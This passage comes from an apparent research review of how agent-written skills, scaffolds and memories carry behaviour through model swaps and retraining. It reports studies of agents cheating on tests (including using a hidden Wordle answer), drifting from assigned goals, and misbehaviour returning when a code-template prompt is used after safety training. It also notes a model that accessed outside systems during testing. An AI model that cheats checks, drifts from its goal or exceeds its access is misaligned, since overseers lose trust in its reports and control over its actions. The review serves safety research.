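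Cheating could also outlast the model that started it. Hu and colleagues passed programs along a chain of models in which each learned from the one before, and only the first saw the original cheater's work. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains and increased in some. A skill library could have the same problem if it accepts any program that passes a weak test.

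An agent can also learn to cheat from its own record. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten rounds of Wordle with a memory that lasted between rounds, and the solution was hidden where they could find it. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The memory may have made cheating easier by recording how to do it, so this isn't clear evidence of habit alone. Still, it shows that a record of misconduct can be harmful even when the model stays the same.

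Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied a different kind of misconduct, drift from an assigned goal. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to choose between profit and low emissions. When working alone, newer models kept to the assigned goal even under pressure. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the settings.

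In the longest version of the test, many of the other models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It could equally be an inherited fault that the models left in place, because their new decisions were right and only the old holdings were wrong. A single portfolio score doesn't distinguish the two, so a developer relying on it might retrain the model to follow its goal better when it mainly needed to sell its predecessor's unsuitable stocks.

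### From inherited sessions to skill libraries

In these experiments, the new model directly sees a recent session or a set of examples. A mature skill library may contain hundreds of entries collected over months, but the agent retrieves only a few at a time. A bad habit might never reach the new model because the library no longer contains it or the agent doesn't retrieve it. Choi and colleagues didn't test agents that search a stored memory.

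A library could also have a stronger effect than the summaries used in the model-switch experiments. Those summaries weakened the old model's influence, but in the fixed-model experiments, agents' own notes and skills often had a greater effect than full records of the same work. This is probably because the notes and skills gave instructions, while the summaries described what had happened. Shortening a record may therefore not make it safer if the short version is written as an instruction.

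The researchers also swapped models instead of retraining them. A retrained model probably shares most of its predecessor's habits, so the measured behavioral shift may be small. A model can accept faulty files even if its habits match its predecessor's, and retraining might not change that unless the training included inherited work. A developer could check by planting a known cheat in a test workspace and running the model before and after retraining, with and without the old conversation. If the cheat survives both with and without the conversation, clearing the history won't be enough, and someone will have to repair the files.

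## Retraining experiments: what happens when weights and skills change together

Researchers have rarely tested an agent's artifacts on the same model before and after retraining. The closest published comparison measures the task performance of a model and a fine-tuned version of it.

### A scaffold moved to a fine-tuned model

*HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) links four agents in a network that plays ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cleaning an object and putting it in the right place. The first agent receives the game's latest message, two others work on it in parallel, and the fourth chooses an action. All four ran on Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights never changed. After each batch of failed chores, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the agents' scaffolds.

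The researchers then ran the evolved scaffolds with two other models. The first, Ornith1.5-9B, is an example of retraining because another team made it by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B. The second, a similarly sized version of Gemma 4, is an example of model replacement because it comes from a different family. Each score covers 109 unseen chores.

| Model | No scaffold | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Survival ratio |
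|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (original) | 11.9% | 16.5% | 69.7% | |
| Ornith1.5-9B (fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B) | 19.3% | 11.9% | 49.5% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (different family) | 8.3% | 9.2% | 68.8% | 1.05 |

Relative to scores without a scaffold, the retrained model lost about half of the scaffold's benefit, while the unrelated model kept all of it. Relative to scores with the initial scaffold, the retrained model kept 71% of the benefit and the unrelated model 112%. The scaffold added 27.5 points less for Ornith than for Qwen, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the loss.

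Gemma was favored by running at higher numerical precision than the other models and using a slightly later version of the scaffold. The scaffold versions differed because the researchers chose the one that did best with each model on separate validation chores. Ornith and Qwen used the same precision and scaffold version, so the comparison between them isn't affected.

Ornith gained less even though it did best of the three models without a scaffold. The initial scaffold reduced its completed chores from 21 to 13 but slightly helped the other two models. Fine-tuning may have changed how Ornith responds to this kind of scaffold in general. Qiu and colleagues describe the transfer as partial but don't investigate why Ornith gained less.

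A new model may therefore respond differently to old artifacts even if it is descended from the old model. But the scaffold still added 30 points to Ornith's score, and a harmful artifact that kept half its effect would be a serious problem. Nobody had fine-tuned Ornith to correct anything in these scaffolds, so we can't infer from this result how much of an artifact's effect would remain if developers trained against the behavior it causes.

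### Alternating scaffold edits with weight updates

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can change both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes an initial scaffold around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and the agent attempts its task. Claude then reads the full log and chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. The training changes only a small adapter attached to the model.

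In all three reported tasks, Claude edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to training.

| Task | Initial scaffold | After scaffold edits | After weight updates as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

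Scaffold edits supplied about two thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four fifths on the gene task, but only 1% on the chip task, where the program's running time fell from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds after the weight updates. These shares depend on the order of the changes, because training always came second and its share includes only what it added after the scaffold had stopped improving.

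Hebbar and colleagues conclude that scaffold edits change how the agent searches, while training gives the model knowledge that no scaffold can supply. Their own examples make this division less clear. On the gene task, the gain from training came with two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers. Anyone could save those lines in the scaffold, where they would work with any model.

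On the legal task, the model wrote programs to classify cases, so training may have improved its programming more than its knowledge of law. The researchers also describe running the training attempts against the test cases. If they did this, training rewarded the model for doing well on the same cases used to score it, and the 70.1% may be too high.

SIA provides three of the cells needed for the four-cell test but lacks the trained model in the initial scaffold. Its published results are therefore compatible with a survival ratio of either 1 or 0 for the scaffold edits on the legal task. The ratio would be 1 if the missing combination scored 33.6%, because the edits would still add 36.5 points. It would be 0 if the combination scored 70.1%, because training would have made the edits unnecessary.

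Training inside a scaffold can also make the model depend on it. Hebbar and colleagues warn that updates to the weights and updates to the scaffold optimize the same score, and that each adapts to a version of the other that will later change. The scaffold may come to exploit quirks of the current weights, and the weights may come to suit the current scaffold. Such an agent can score well but fail when either part changes.

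### Moving a skill into the weights

Some researchers give a model skills during training and then remove them, a method they call internalization. They want the model to perform well without having to load skills or risk retrieving the wrong one. But if a skill contains a fault and the model absorbs it, deleting the skill file no longer removes the behavior.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training strengthens the attempts that score best. They withdraw the skills in stages:

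1. The model begins practicing with all the skill files available.
2. At regular intervals, the system tests it with and without the skills on tasks matched to each file. The difference in accuracy measures how much that file still helps.
3. The system drops files that no longer help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to a limit.
4. The limit falls in equal steps to zero, so the last stage of training uses no skills.

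With six files and three stages, for example, the limits would be six, three and zero. The second step repeatedly measures the artifact's effect, as defined in the four-cell test, while the weights change.

After this training, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 87.9% of ALFWorld chores without skills, compared with 78.2% for a similar system that had never used any. The benefit may depend on model size. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran *SKILL0* themselves and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. *SKILL0* did better with a 7-billion-parameter model (78.1% against 71.7%) but worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (57.6% against 67.9%).

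In their own method, Shi and colleagues adjust the skills to the model's progress. When the model succeeds on fewer than 30% of attempts at a type of task, a second model may add advice. The second model mainly revises the advice at intermediate success rates and cuts it back once the rate reaches 85%. After 150 rounds of training, the researchers delete all the advice.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored 80.7% on ALFWorld without the stored advice and 79.1% with it restored. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% without it and 90.0% with it. The advice therefore had almost no remaining effect, and its survival ratio would be close to 0, provided it had helped the old model.

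For an unwanted behavior, the same pattern would be dangerous. A developer might see the low ratio and conclude that retraining had stopped the bad skill from working, when the model had actually learned to behave that way without it. The developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring the rate without the artifact. If it has risen to the level that the old model reached with the artifact, the behavior is now in the weights, and the developer has to train it out.

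### Absorbed text or ordinary practice

A model that improves during training with skills has also had a lot of practice at the task. To show that the model absorbed the skills, an experiment needs a comparison model that had the same practice without them.

*SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports large improvements but lacks this comparison for its most direct test. The model first attempts a task without help, then writes candidate skills based on those attempts. The system estimates whether each skill would make successful behavior more likely and failures less likely. It uses the best candidate for four more attempts, but only if its estimate is positive.

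To test for absorption, Zhong and colleagues chose training tasks on which skills had helped early in training. They returned to the same tasks later and measured success without skills. The gains were:

- **WebShop**, a simulated online store: 19.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 39.5
- **ALFWorld**: 29.6 points (20.4 to 38.9)
- **ScienceWorld**, a set of simulated experiments: 65.0 points (56.0 to 73.5)
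- **τ²-Bench**, which tests customer service: 16.6 points (10.7 to 22.5)

These gains show that the model learned to do the tasks without skills, but not that it learned from the skills. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on the ALFWorld test from 35.6% to 85.6% without any skill text, so practice alone could account for a gain of 29.6 points. The choice of tasks also makes a rise more likely. If skills helped on a task early on, the model had probably been failing it without them. Some of those failures were bad luck, so scores would tend to rise on a second measurement even without further learning.

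In another of their comparisons, the model still learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts. This gives a better idea of how much the skills contributed.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 85.6% | 36.5% |
| Learns to write skills but never uses them | 90.3% | 41.5% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 45.1% |

The full method beat ordinary training by 9.2 points on ALFWorld, but about half of that advantage remained when the model never used a skill. Using the skills added 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 3.6 on WebShop. These gains don't prove that the model absorbed the skills' text. A skill can help the model first succeed at a hard task, and training then strengthens the actions that worked, so the model could learn those actions without retaining the advice itself.

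Shi and colleagues tried to detect absorption more directly. They wrote ten short rules for ALFWorld from a model's successes and failures, then trained two copies of the model, one with the rules in its prompt and one without. They then took 24 successful runs that the original model had produced with the rules and measured how likely each trained model was to produce the same text, word by word, without seeing the rules.

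After 50 rounds, the gap in likelihood with and without the rules had shrunk by 38.3%. This could be because the model did better without the rules or because it did worse with them, so it is more useful to compare it with the copy trained without them. When neither model was given the rules, the one trained with them gave each piece of text an average probability of about 55%, compared with 53% for the other.

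The difference is in the expected direction but small. All 24 runs came from two games, and 16 of them were attempts at the same chore. On 16 new chores, the model trained with the rules succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and the other model in 17.7%. Scores varied so much across each model's five training runs that this gap could be due to chance.

Restoring the rules raised the first model's success rate to 34.4%, so it had not absorbed everything in them. Shi and colleagues limit the finding to this narrow set of tasks.

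A clearer test would use a rule that earns no reward. For example, the skill might tell the agent to check drawers before shelves in games where the order makes no difference. Ordinary practice would not teach the model to prefer drawers, so if it still checked them first after the skill file was removed, the preference must have come from the text. Such a test would also be more relevant to safety, because many unwanted habits are incidental to the task that training rewards.

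### Training that works only while the skill is present

A model can also learn to rely on a skill instead of absorbing it. SkillRL, an earlier method, keeps a skill library in the prompt throughout training. When Shi and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success fell from 71.9% with the library to 47.4% without it, below the 67.9% reached by ordinary training without skills. The larger model relied on the library much less. Without the library, it scored 84.8%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary training.

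The usual reward doesn't discourage this dependence, because a success counts the same whether or not the model needed the skill. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks with and without the skill during training and gives extra credit for success without it. On ALFWorld and WebShop, its models outperformed the strongest earlier internalization method by 5.5% and 4.4% when neither had skills.

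Safety training could have the same problem. Suppose developers train an agent to ask before deleting files, while a particular skill is always in the prompt. The agent might learn to ask only when it sees that skill. If they later removed the skill as a precaution, the agent could stop asking.

### Safety training and what is in the prompt

The opposite case is training a model to correct a fault while the artifact is absent, then adding the artifact back. No study here tests this with an agent-written skill, but experiments with ordinary prompts show that good behavior can depend on context.

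Researchers already knew that fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without telling the user also leads the model to misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such models by training them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

The repaired models could pass the standard test questions, but the misbehavior returned when the prompt required answers in a Python code template. The template contained no harmful request and only resembled the training material that had caused the misbehavior.

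A related experiment measured this effect by mixing insecure code and good conversations in one training set. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the template and to less than 0.4% without it. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and below 2.1%. A developer who tested only without the template would think both models were nearly free of the problem.

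An agent's skills often contain code templates, so a harmless skill could plausibly trigger a fault that safety training appeared to remove. However, Dubiński and colleagues tested models answering questions, not agents carrying out tasks.

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for a bad behavior during training so that the model associates it with the request. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. With no system prompt, the models very rarely misbehaved in ways beyond writing insecure code, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought this wider misbehavior back. Prompts that mentioned writing code also brought it back to some degree, including one that told the model to write secure code.

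A second 2025 paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* used harmless traits to study how this works. In one experiment, training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brevity during training, the model later became almost as playful as it would have without the request, but hardly any briefer. They also tested the trained model with the request still in the prompt. This comes close to the comparison we need, but training rewarded the traits instead of penalizing them, and the researchers wrote the request themselves.

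The prompts in these experiments also differ from a bad skill in that they bring back behavior that earlier training had put into the weights. A skill written after training can cause a fault by telling the model what to do, even if the model has no tendency toward it. Safety training might work better against such a skill than against a reminder of old training data, or it might work worse because developers also train models to follow instructions.

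### The missing experiment

A direct test of the question would start with one model and one agent-written artifact that makes a particular fault more common. Experimenters would retrain two copies of the model against that fault, one with the artifact in the prompt and one without it. They would then test the original and both retrained models with and without the artifact, which gives six conditions.

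The table continues the invented example of a skill that makes an agent skip a safety check. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent skips the check. Two are ranges because we can't predict those results from existing studies.

| Model | Without artifact | With artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% |
| Retrained without the artifact | 5% | 10% to 45% |
| Retrained with the artifact | 5% to 20% | 10% |

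After the model is retrained without the artifact, the artifact is restored. If the model then shows the fault in 45% of runs, the survival ratio is 1, as in the earlier example. If it shows the fault in 10% of runs, the ratio is 0.125.

If the model retrained with the artifact had a fault rate of 5% without it, that would mean the good behavior had become general. A fault rate of 20% would mean the model behaves better only when it sees the artifact. The ratio would then be −0.25, and deleting the bad skill would double the fault rate from 10% to 20%.

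Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

- The artifact must stay unchanged throughout, so the agent can't rewrite it between tests.
- Both retrained models need the same tasks, the same amount of training and the same penalty for the fault.
- A further model should have the same practice without the penalty, to separate the effect of safety training from ordinary learning.
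- The final tests should measure the fault with a different check from the one used in training, because the model may have learned to satisfy that check.
- The tests should include other artifacts that cause the same fault, since a deployed agent will have skills that its developers never saw.

The artifact also needs to have a large effect on behavior, or the survival ratio will be too imprecise. With 400 runs in each condition, a survival ratio of 1 in the example above would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. But Zhang and colleagues' benign skills raised the unsafe action rate by only about 10 points on average, which would widen the interval to about 0 to 2. The permission notes in *The Memory Trap* would work better because some of them raised the rate of unchecked actions by tens of points. The experimenters would need an open-weight model that responds to such notes just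 as strongly.

They should also repeat each kind of training several times, because repeated runs of the same method in Shi and colleagues' tests sometimes differed by more than 20 points. One of their runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took eight processors about 22 hours, so a university group could run a small version of the experiment. A model strong enough to do real work would need much more computing.

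A final stage could give each model an empty skill library and let it write new skills while it works, to see whether a retrained model writes the same bad skill again.

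## Observation: how skills and scaffolds are maintained in use

In an experiment, the artifact stays the same while the model changes, but in ordinary use people can edit or delete it at any time. How long its effect lasts therefore also depends on whether anyone revises it when a new model arrives. The best public evidence comes from GitHub, where many projects keep skills alongside their code and each saved change, or commit, stays on record.

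### Two studies of skills on GitHub

Gao, Baltes and colleagues reported on 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and 23,199 skills from 5,876 software projects (*From Registry to Repository*, July 2026). By comparing names and text, they traced 3,709 of the project skills to the registry. Their maintenance results cover the 16,244 project skills that deal with software engineering.

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits. Its main sample includes only skills with more than three commits, so it leaves out skills that people wrote and never changed again.

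Many skills are never edited. In Gao and colleagues' sample, 58.8% changed at least once after they were added. Of the skills Huang and colleagues collected, 64.3% had at least two commits before filtering. In both studies, more than a third of the skills had therefore never changed, though the format was only about half a year old when the researchers collected their data. Even among the skills that passed Huang and colleagues' filter, 58.5% had fewer than five edits and only 4% had more than 20. Most of those heavily edited skills came with extra documents, scripts or other files tied to a particular project.

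After being copied into a project, 47.4% of copied skills changed, compared with 60.8% of other skills. Gao and colleagues' counts also imply that about 1,210 copies had a source that later changed, and nearly four in five of those copies did not incorporate the change. If an author fixed a dangerous skill in the registry, most existing copies would probably still have the problem.

### What the edits change

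Gao and colleagues sorted the changes to 444 skills by hand. For 188 copied skills, they compared the copy with its source at the time of copying. For 256 skills with no known source, they compared the first version with the latest one. The table shows the share of these changed skills that had each kind of edit.

| Kind of edit | On copying | In later maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Operating instructions, such as steps and tool use | 56.9% | 61.6% |
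| Background knowledge and attached files | 46.3% | 50.2% |
| Name, description and other metadata | 40.4% | 43.1% |
| Behavioral constraints | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| Compatibility with tools and platforms | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Layout and wording | 55.9% | 30.6% |

Behavioral constraints are rules about what the agent must, must not or should do. The percentages above cover only skills that changed, and most copied skills were nearly identical to their source. Across all the skills, people changed these rules in roughly 8% of copied skills when copying them, and in roughly 17% of the other skills during later maintenance.

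Later maintenance edits to strict rules mostly added prohibitions. For example, one monitoring skill gained a rule against writing to its memory store through raw shell commands. Given the *Skill-Use* results on prohibitions, these additions may be among the edits most likely to keep working under a new model.

People rarely edited the instructions in a skill that govern how the agent deals with its user. Fewer than 2% of the changed skills had edits to such instructions, though 63% of a separate sample of 180 skills contained them. They include rules on when to ask permission, such as one in a project-management skill that requires confirmation before the agent deletes a branch. Rules of this kind are likely to last even if they are bad, like the overly broad permission notes in *The Memory Trap*.

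Huang and colleagues had no category for behavioral constraints, but they found a similar neglect of safety checks. Among 5,628 frequently edited skills, steps for verifying results accounted for 4.7% of the changes and steps for recovering from failure for 7.1%. This is partly because many skills had no such steps to edit. In the wider sample, only 35.2% of skills had verification steps and 49.6% had recovery steps.

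Both studies also suggest that most public skills rely on written instructions, the kind of artifact that depends most on the model. Only 14.6% of the skills in Huang and colleagues' study contained scripts.

### New models and agent authors

Neither study shows how often people revise a skill because the model has changed. Huang and colleagues labeled the motive for each edit with a language model, whose labels matched human ones 84% of the time. Their categories include changes in tools, data formats and the environment where a skill runs, but not a new model. If a developer added a missing step because a new model no longer took it without being told, the edit would probably count as making the skill more complete, which was the most common motive.

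The closest evidence in Gao and colleagues' study concerns moving skills between agents. People adapted 23 of the 188 copied skills to another platform, for instance by removing a header written for Claude. Gao and colleagues comment that maintaining a skill written for one agent largely means porting it to others, such as Codex. But in their coded sample, people ported skills only when first copying them, and none of the 256 maintained skills had such an edit. Changing a header also makes a skill load correctly but doesn't test whether the new model follows it.

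Huang and colleagues also found that 83.1% of consecutive edits came within a week of each other and only 6.0% were more than a month apart. They suggest that people adjust a skill quickly after first using it and then leave it alone. It doesn't look like people regularly revise skills after each model release. A more direct test would compare edit dates with release dates, and Huang and colleagues have published the data needed to try it.

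The studies also can't separate skills written by agents from those written by people. Both describe skill authors as developers, but a developer may save a skill that an agent wrote. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues identified AI-assisted programming sessions by their AI-co-authored commits. The same method could find some agent-written skills, but it would miss any that a person saved without crediting the agent.

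Agent-written skills may get even less maintenance than these figures suggest, because the GitHub studies cover only skills that someone chose to keep in a public project. An agent that saves skills on a user's own machine might never publish them, and the user might not know they exist.

### A scaffold built for one model and trimmed for the next

An engineering post by Prithvi Rajasekaran, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes how people revised a scaffold when the model changed. The scaffold lets Claude build complete applications over several hours. It was designed by people rather than written by an agent, but some of its parts made up for one model's weaknesses.

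Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when it believed it was nearing its prompt length limit, a behavior Anthropic called "context anxiety". Summarizing the conversation so far did not fix it, so an earlier version of the scaffold periodically cleared the prompt and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Opus 4.5 largely did not show the behavior, and Rajasekaran removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later account of the same change, calls the resets "dead weight" on the newer model.

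The version for Opus 4.5 divided the work among three agents:

- **The planner** expanded a short request into a full specification.
- **The generator** wrote the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- **The evaluator** clicked through the running application after each sprint and sent the work back if it fell short on any criterion.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator also agreed on what would count as finished. In one test, which was to build a program for making retro video games, this version cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. But its game worked, while the single agent's did not respond to the controls.

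Rajasekaran then looked for parts of the scaffold to remove. Cutting it back drastically made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one component at a time and reviewing the finished application. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. With the new model, he removed the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

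The evaluator stayed too, but it now checked the work only once, at the end. Rajasekaran found it worthwhile only for tasks that the model could not yet do reliably alone. In a test that produced music software, it still caught a recording button that didn't record anything.

The evidence for these choices is one engineer's judgment of a small number of applications. The new model arrived while he was simplifying the scaffold, so we can't be sure how much of the old design Opus 4.5 had needed. Still, removing one component at a time is a practical version of the four-cell test and can reveal parts that no longer help.

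Rajasekaran had a strong reason to review the scaffold, since it was slow and expensive. A bad skill that adds a few lines to the prompt costs almost nothing, so nobody would have the same reason to review it. The test also measured the quality of the applications. Removing a component that stopped the agent from exposing private files might not have affected that quality, so a developer could have discarded the component as unnecessary.

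Rajasekaran removed parts that had stopped helping, but most people who maintain skills mainly add to them. In the later maintenance that Gao and colleagues classified, additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1. Old workarounds can therefore pile up even in maintained skills.

### When the scaffold grows around the same model

This growth can affect old skills that nobody has changed. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose scaffolds expanded in three to six stages while the model's weights stayed fixed. They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and gradually added the tools, skills or specialist agents those tasks require, starting with the most widely needed. At each stage, a fresh agent attempted both the new tasks and the old ones. It still had everything it needed for the old tasks, but it had more options to choose from.

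Performance on earlier tasks fell, an effect Ke and colleagues call harness-induced forgetting. The table compares their main figures for this drop with overall pass rates for agents running on GPT-5. The researchers measured those pass rates both when agents had exactly the capabilities each task required and when they had every capability released so far.

| What expanded | Drop on earlier tasks | Pass rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym | Pass rate on Agents' Last Exam |
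|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 12.1% | 26.0% → 30.2% | 11.6% → 12.2% |
| Skills | 13.8% | 18.9% → 18.9% | 7.4% → 8.3% |
| Specialist agents | 46.4% | 6.5% → 8.8% | 5.3% → 4.2% |

Overall pass rates mostly held steady or rose, so a developer who watched only the average could miss the losses on older work. Extra tools sometimes helped, although on EnterpriseOps-Gym the agent processed nearly three times as much text when given the full set of tools.

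The size of the forgetting is uncertain. Ke and colleagues call it mild for skills and substantially smaller than for tools, but the headline figures don't match that description. The drops are also relative to low starting scores. On Agents' Last Exam, the agents passed only about seven of the 63 tool tasks, so a difference of one or two tasks could change the percentage a lot.

In a second set of tests, agents carried their own artifacts from stage to stage. GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's standing instructions, helped agents retain old abilities as their set of tools grew. But on Agents' Last Exam, it reduced performance on tasks involving newly added tools by 28.5%, though agents passed so few tasks that this figure is also unreliable. Instructions written for a small set of tools may make an agent less likely to use new ones.

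The model also strongly affected whether agents used the skills. Systems running on GPT-5 invoked almost none of them. When Ke and colleagues offered only the skills each task required, Codex with GPT-5.5 invoked 82% of them and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 invoked 15%. A model upgrade could therefore lead agents to start using a skill library that had gone unused.

These results complicate the survival ratio because an artifact might lose its effect if the library grows between the old model's test and the new one's, and the agent now picks a different skill. An experimenter has to keep the rest of the library fixed as well as the artifact being tested.

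### What triggers a new safety assessment

A developer could catch such harmful changes by reassessing the agent whenever its scaffold changes significantly. The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out when they will assess their systems for catastrophic risks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that training events mostly determine the timing, so scaffold changes between assessments can go unexamined, even if they bring the agent closer to the frozen-weight ceiling. They are partly right, but the frameworks differ.

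| Company | Events that prompt an assessment | Whether a changed scaffold counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A date every three to six months; a significantly more capable public model; an internal model that may pose significantly greater risks | Not by itself |
| OpenAI | Among others, an agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier | Yes, if the advance is large enough |
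| Google DeepMind | The end of a post-training run, according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Not by itself, on their account |

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not the company has trained anything new. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues attribute a different trigger to this version: a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The current timing rules contain no such trigger, which probably comes from an earlier version.

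A scaffold could still bring a model into Anthropic's reports indirectly. The reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If a new scaffold allowed the company to start using an existing model this way, the reports would have to cover that model even though its weights hadn't changed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a scaffold trigger. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote its clause on agentic systems, which covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and point out that the company decides what counts as a substantial advance. The clause may also change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal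 testing.

All three companies account for what a scaffold can add by testing their models with scaffolds, but there is a gap in what happens between assessments. OpenAI describes any single round of this testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

These triggers are based mainly on increases in capability, but an artifact can make an agent less safe without making it more capable. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, stored strategies made agents refuse fewer harmful requests. The same change in a deployed agent might not count as an advance in the capability frontier. The frameworks are also meant for catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to apply when a customer's agent saves a bad script, and whoever runs the agent has to catch the problem.

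### Versioning, review and rollback

Storing skills in a version-control system such as Git makes part of this work easy, because people can see what changed and when, and restore an earlier version. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic keeps the record of a session outside the scaffold, so engineers can replace the scaffold and let the new one continue from the last recorded event. A new model that reads the full record may copy old habits from it, but the new scaffold can filter what the model sees.

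Version histories don't show which model someone used to test a skill. A skill's author could record this in the Agent Skills format's optional compatibility field, but Gao and colleagues found that only 4.0% of registry skills and 3.2% of project skills used the field at all. Without such a record, a developer who changes models can't quickly find the skills that need retesting.

Review is also less effective than people may expect. Huang and colleagues used two automatic scanners to examine 876 commits meant to improve a skill's security. The number of serious warnings fell in 15.2% of cases with one scanner and 10.8% with the other, rose in 12.5% and 7.3%, and otherwise stayed the same. Scanners can miss real improvements, so this doesn't prove that most of the edits failed, but a commit message about security is weak evidence that a skill has become safer. Outsiders can also plant lasting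 faults in skill libraries, for example by publishing malicious skills for others to copy.

Huang and colleagues recommend regression tests, which replay typical tasks before and after a skill changes and compare success, safety and cost. A developer could run the same tests when only the model changes. For a large library, it makes sense to start with skills that can delete files, spend money or change permissions, which could do the most damage if the new model used them differently. A separate action guard could limit the harm in the meantime.

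A developer who rolls back a skill also needs to test the restored version with the current model before using it again. For example, a developer might change models in March, find a fault in a skill in June and restore the January version. That version may have worked well only because the old model always asked before deleting files.
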